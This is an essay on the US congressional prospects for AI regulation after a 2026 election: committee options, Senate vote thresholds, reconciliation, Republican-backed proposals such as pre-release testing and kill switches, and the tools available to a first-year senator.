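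The same disagreement could affect the contest to lead the Senate. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is challenging Chuck Schumer, who supported Haley Stevens against El-Sayed in the primary. Van Hollen's AI plan begins with an argument very like El-Sayed's, that the American people, not "a small handful of tech leaders", should decide how AI develops. His remedies are more conventional, and closer to the plan of El-Sayed's primary rival Mallory McMorrow than to El-Sayed's. They include mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies, liability for developers, stronger export controls and more openness about how the industry finances itself (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

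Van Hollen was answering a letter of 19 November from John Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, who asked both contenders for a "day-one plan". Hickenlooper wants outside testing, measures against cyberattacks and biological weapons, and rules that hold companies accountable. He also suggests that Congress "consider banning Recursive Self-Improvement". So a moderate Democrat is already interested in one of El-Sayed's most drastic proposals, though he doesn't mention a pause or public ownership in the letter.

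### A committee for AI

Hickenlooper also proposed a Select Committee on AI, a temporary Senate panel. Others had already asked for one. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan version on 29 September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Ruben Gallego of Arizona wanted one to hold hearings on national security, jobs, elections, children's safety and energy, according to his office. Van Hollen prefers a joint committee with the House. The Center for American Progress does too, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, and is most concerned about AI that automates AI research.

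The argument for a special committee is that no single committee in Congress is in charge of AI. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee handles technology standards, Judiciary handles liability, Armed Services handles weapons and Banking handles some export controls. A bill like El-Sayed's October plan would involve all four, and each chair could delay it. A special committee could also hire technical staff and follow the subject for two years.

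Select committees usually investigate and make recommendations, while permanent committees keep the power to write bills. In 2007, House Democrats created a select committee on global warming that could not write bills. The Energy and Commerce Committee wrote the climate bill that passed the House in 2009, and the Senate never voted on it. An AI committee with no power over bills could similarly hold good hearings that lead to no law, while giving other committees an excuse to wait for its report.

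The Senate can set up its own committee without the House or the president, and a joint committee needs the approval of both chambers but not Trump's. Republicans could still try to block the Senate's resolution by refusing to end debate, though they might not want to. The Senate voted 77–0 to create its select committee on Watergate in 1973, when a Republican was president.

### The votes needed

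Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats "could hold as many as 56 seats" in the Senate. The table uses that figure and assumes that all members vote and all Democrats vote together.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the Senate once debate has ended | 51 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 72 if Democrats hold a bare majority of 218, or 50 if they hold 240 |

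Democrats will not all support El-Sayed's more radical proposals. If ten of them opposed a pause, its supporters would need 14 Republicans to end debate and 21 to override a veto. Senators who have just won in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas have reasons to hesitate before voting to take half of a company's shares.

Democrats could abolish the 60-vote requirement with a simple majority, as the Senate did for most nominations in 2013. That would do little to help an AI bill become law while Trump is president, because he could still veto it. A bill with the 67 Senate votes needed to override him would already meet the 60-vote requirement.

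Budget reconciliation is another way around the 60 votes. It lets the Senate pass a bill on taxes and spending by a simple majority, though Trump could still veto it. Senators can have a provision removed if its effect on the budget is merely incidental. El-Sayed's automation levy could qualify, and perhaps Sanders's tax on shares. The rules for public directors probably could not, and a pause almost certainly could not. Reconciliation would therefore favor the parts of El-Sayed's program that raise money over the parts that make AI safer.

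Trump's position therefore matters more than anything else in the table, and he will be president for the whole of the new Congress. McQue (2026) writes in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats* that Democrats should expect "stiff opposition" from an administration with a hands-off policy on AI. Trump has called concerns about AI a hoax, but he doesn't object to every restriction. He signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025, and his Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June.

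The annual defense bill may be the best opportunity. Congress passes one every year, and members often attach measures that would struggle to pass on their own. When Trump vetoed the bill in December 2020, both chambers overrode him within days, the only veto override of his first term. Rules about AI in nuclear command or the security of model weights would fit in a defense bill, unlike a public majority on OpenAI's board.

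### What Republicans might support

Some of El-Sayed's proposals resemble bills that Republicans have sponsored or ideas they have supported:

| Proposal | Republican support or opposition |
|---|---|
| Kill switch | Representative Nathaniel Moran sponsors a bill with the Democrat Ted Lieu |
| Testing before release | Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in 2025 |
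| Whistleblower protection | Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in 2025, and Governor Spencer Cox supports the idea |
| Tracing advanced chips | Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in 2025 |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement | Casar hopes a bill limited to this would attract some |
| Public shares in AI companies | Trump is interested in voluntary stakes, but Sacks opposes Sanders's version |
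| Pause on frontier AI | House Speaker Mike Johnson and Cox oppose a moratorium |

Testing is the most important of these for public oversight. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have set up a testing program in the Energy Department and stopped companies from deploying an advanced system that hadn't gone through it. The program is close to the agency in El-Sayed's June plan, and it would keep testing out of the Commerce Department. Even with every Democrat in favor, the bill would need three Republicans besides Hawley to end debate.

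His proposal for public majorities on company boards seems the least likely to become law. Republicans who distrust AI companies tend to distrust government control at least as much, and many Democrats would probably distrust it too while Trump could appoint the directors.

Some people on the right support going further on superintelligence. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, signed a public statement in 2025 calling for a ban on developing it until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Bannon has no vote in Congress, but Republican senators may listen to his audience.

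Democrats who want an agency quickly have another difficulty, which is that Trump would choose its head and his administration would write its first rules. They could accept this and try to limit the damage by writing the standards and the right of appeal into the statute. Or they could wait for a new president in 2029, which would leave frontier AI without a federal safety law for two more years. Given how fast the models are improving, passing a narrow law soon looks better than waiting for a comprehensive one.

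### What a first-year senator can do

El-Sayed will have one vote in a hundred and very little seniority, which still governs much of the Senate's work. His influence will depend more on his committee assignments than on his speeches. A seat on the Commerce Committee would let him question officials who oversee the federal center that tests AI models, and offer amendments to AI bills before they reach the floor. An amendment in committee needs only a majority of the members present, whereas the majority leader can often prevent amendments on the floor.

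Investigations don't need Trump's signature. From January, Democratic committee chairs can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the inquiries that members have promised. On 23 November, the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging" investigation of Nvidia and the Commerce Department.

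A committee could, for example, subpoena whatever OpenAI has not disclosed about the Hugging Face breach. If the company refused, the Senate could ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena without relying on Trump's Justice Department. This would give the public some of the inspection power El-Sayed wants without a new agency. But committees would usually investigate only after something had gone wrong, and they can't order a company to stop training a model.

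El-Sayed can't issue a subpoena alone, but he can press a chair to issue one and make good use of his few minutes at each hearing. At her first Senate Banking Committee hearing, in February 2013, Elizabeth Warren asked bank regulators when they had last taken a big Wall Street bank to trial. They struggled to answer, and the video spread widely. Her first bill, to lower interest rates on student loans, did not pass. El-Sayed is a practiced speaker and already well known, so he could probably draw as much attention to AI.

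He could also slow the Senate down. It does most of its routine business by unanimous consent, so a single senator who objects can make a vote that would have taken minutes take days. In 2023 Tommy Tuberville of Alabama, then in his third year, held up more than 400 military promotions for months over the Pentagon's abortion policy, then dropped most of his holds without changing the policy. El-Sayed could object to Commerce Department nominees until the department published its standards for restricting AI models. That demand would be much easier to meet than a demand for a pause, and some Republicans might agree with it.
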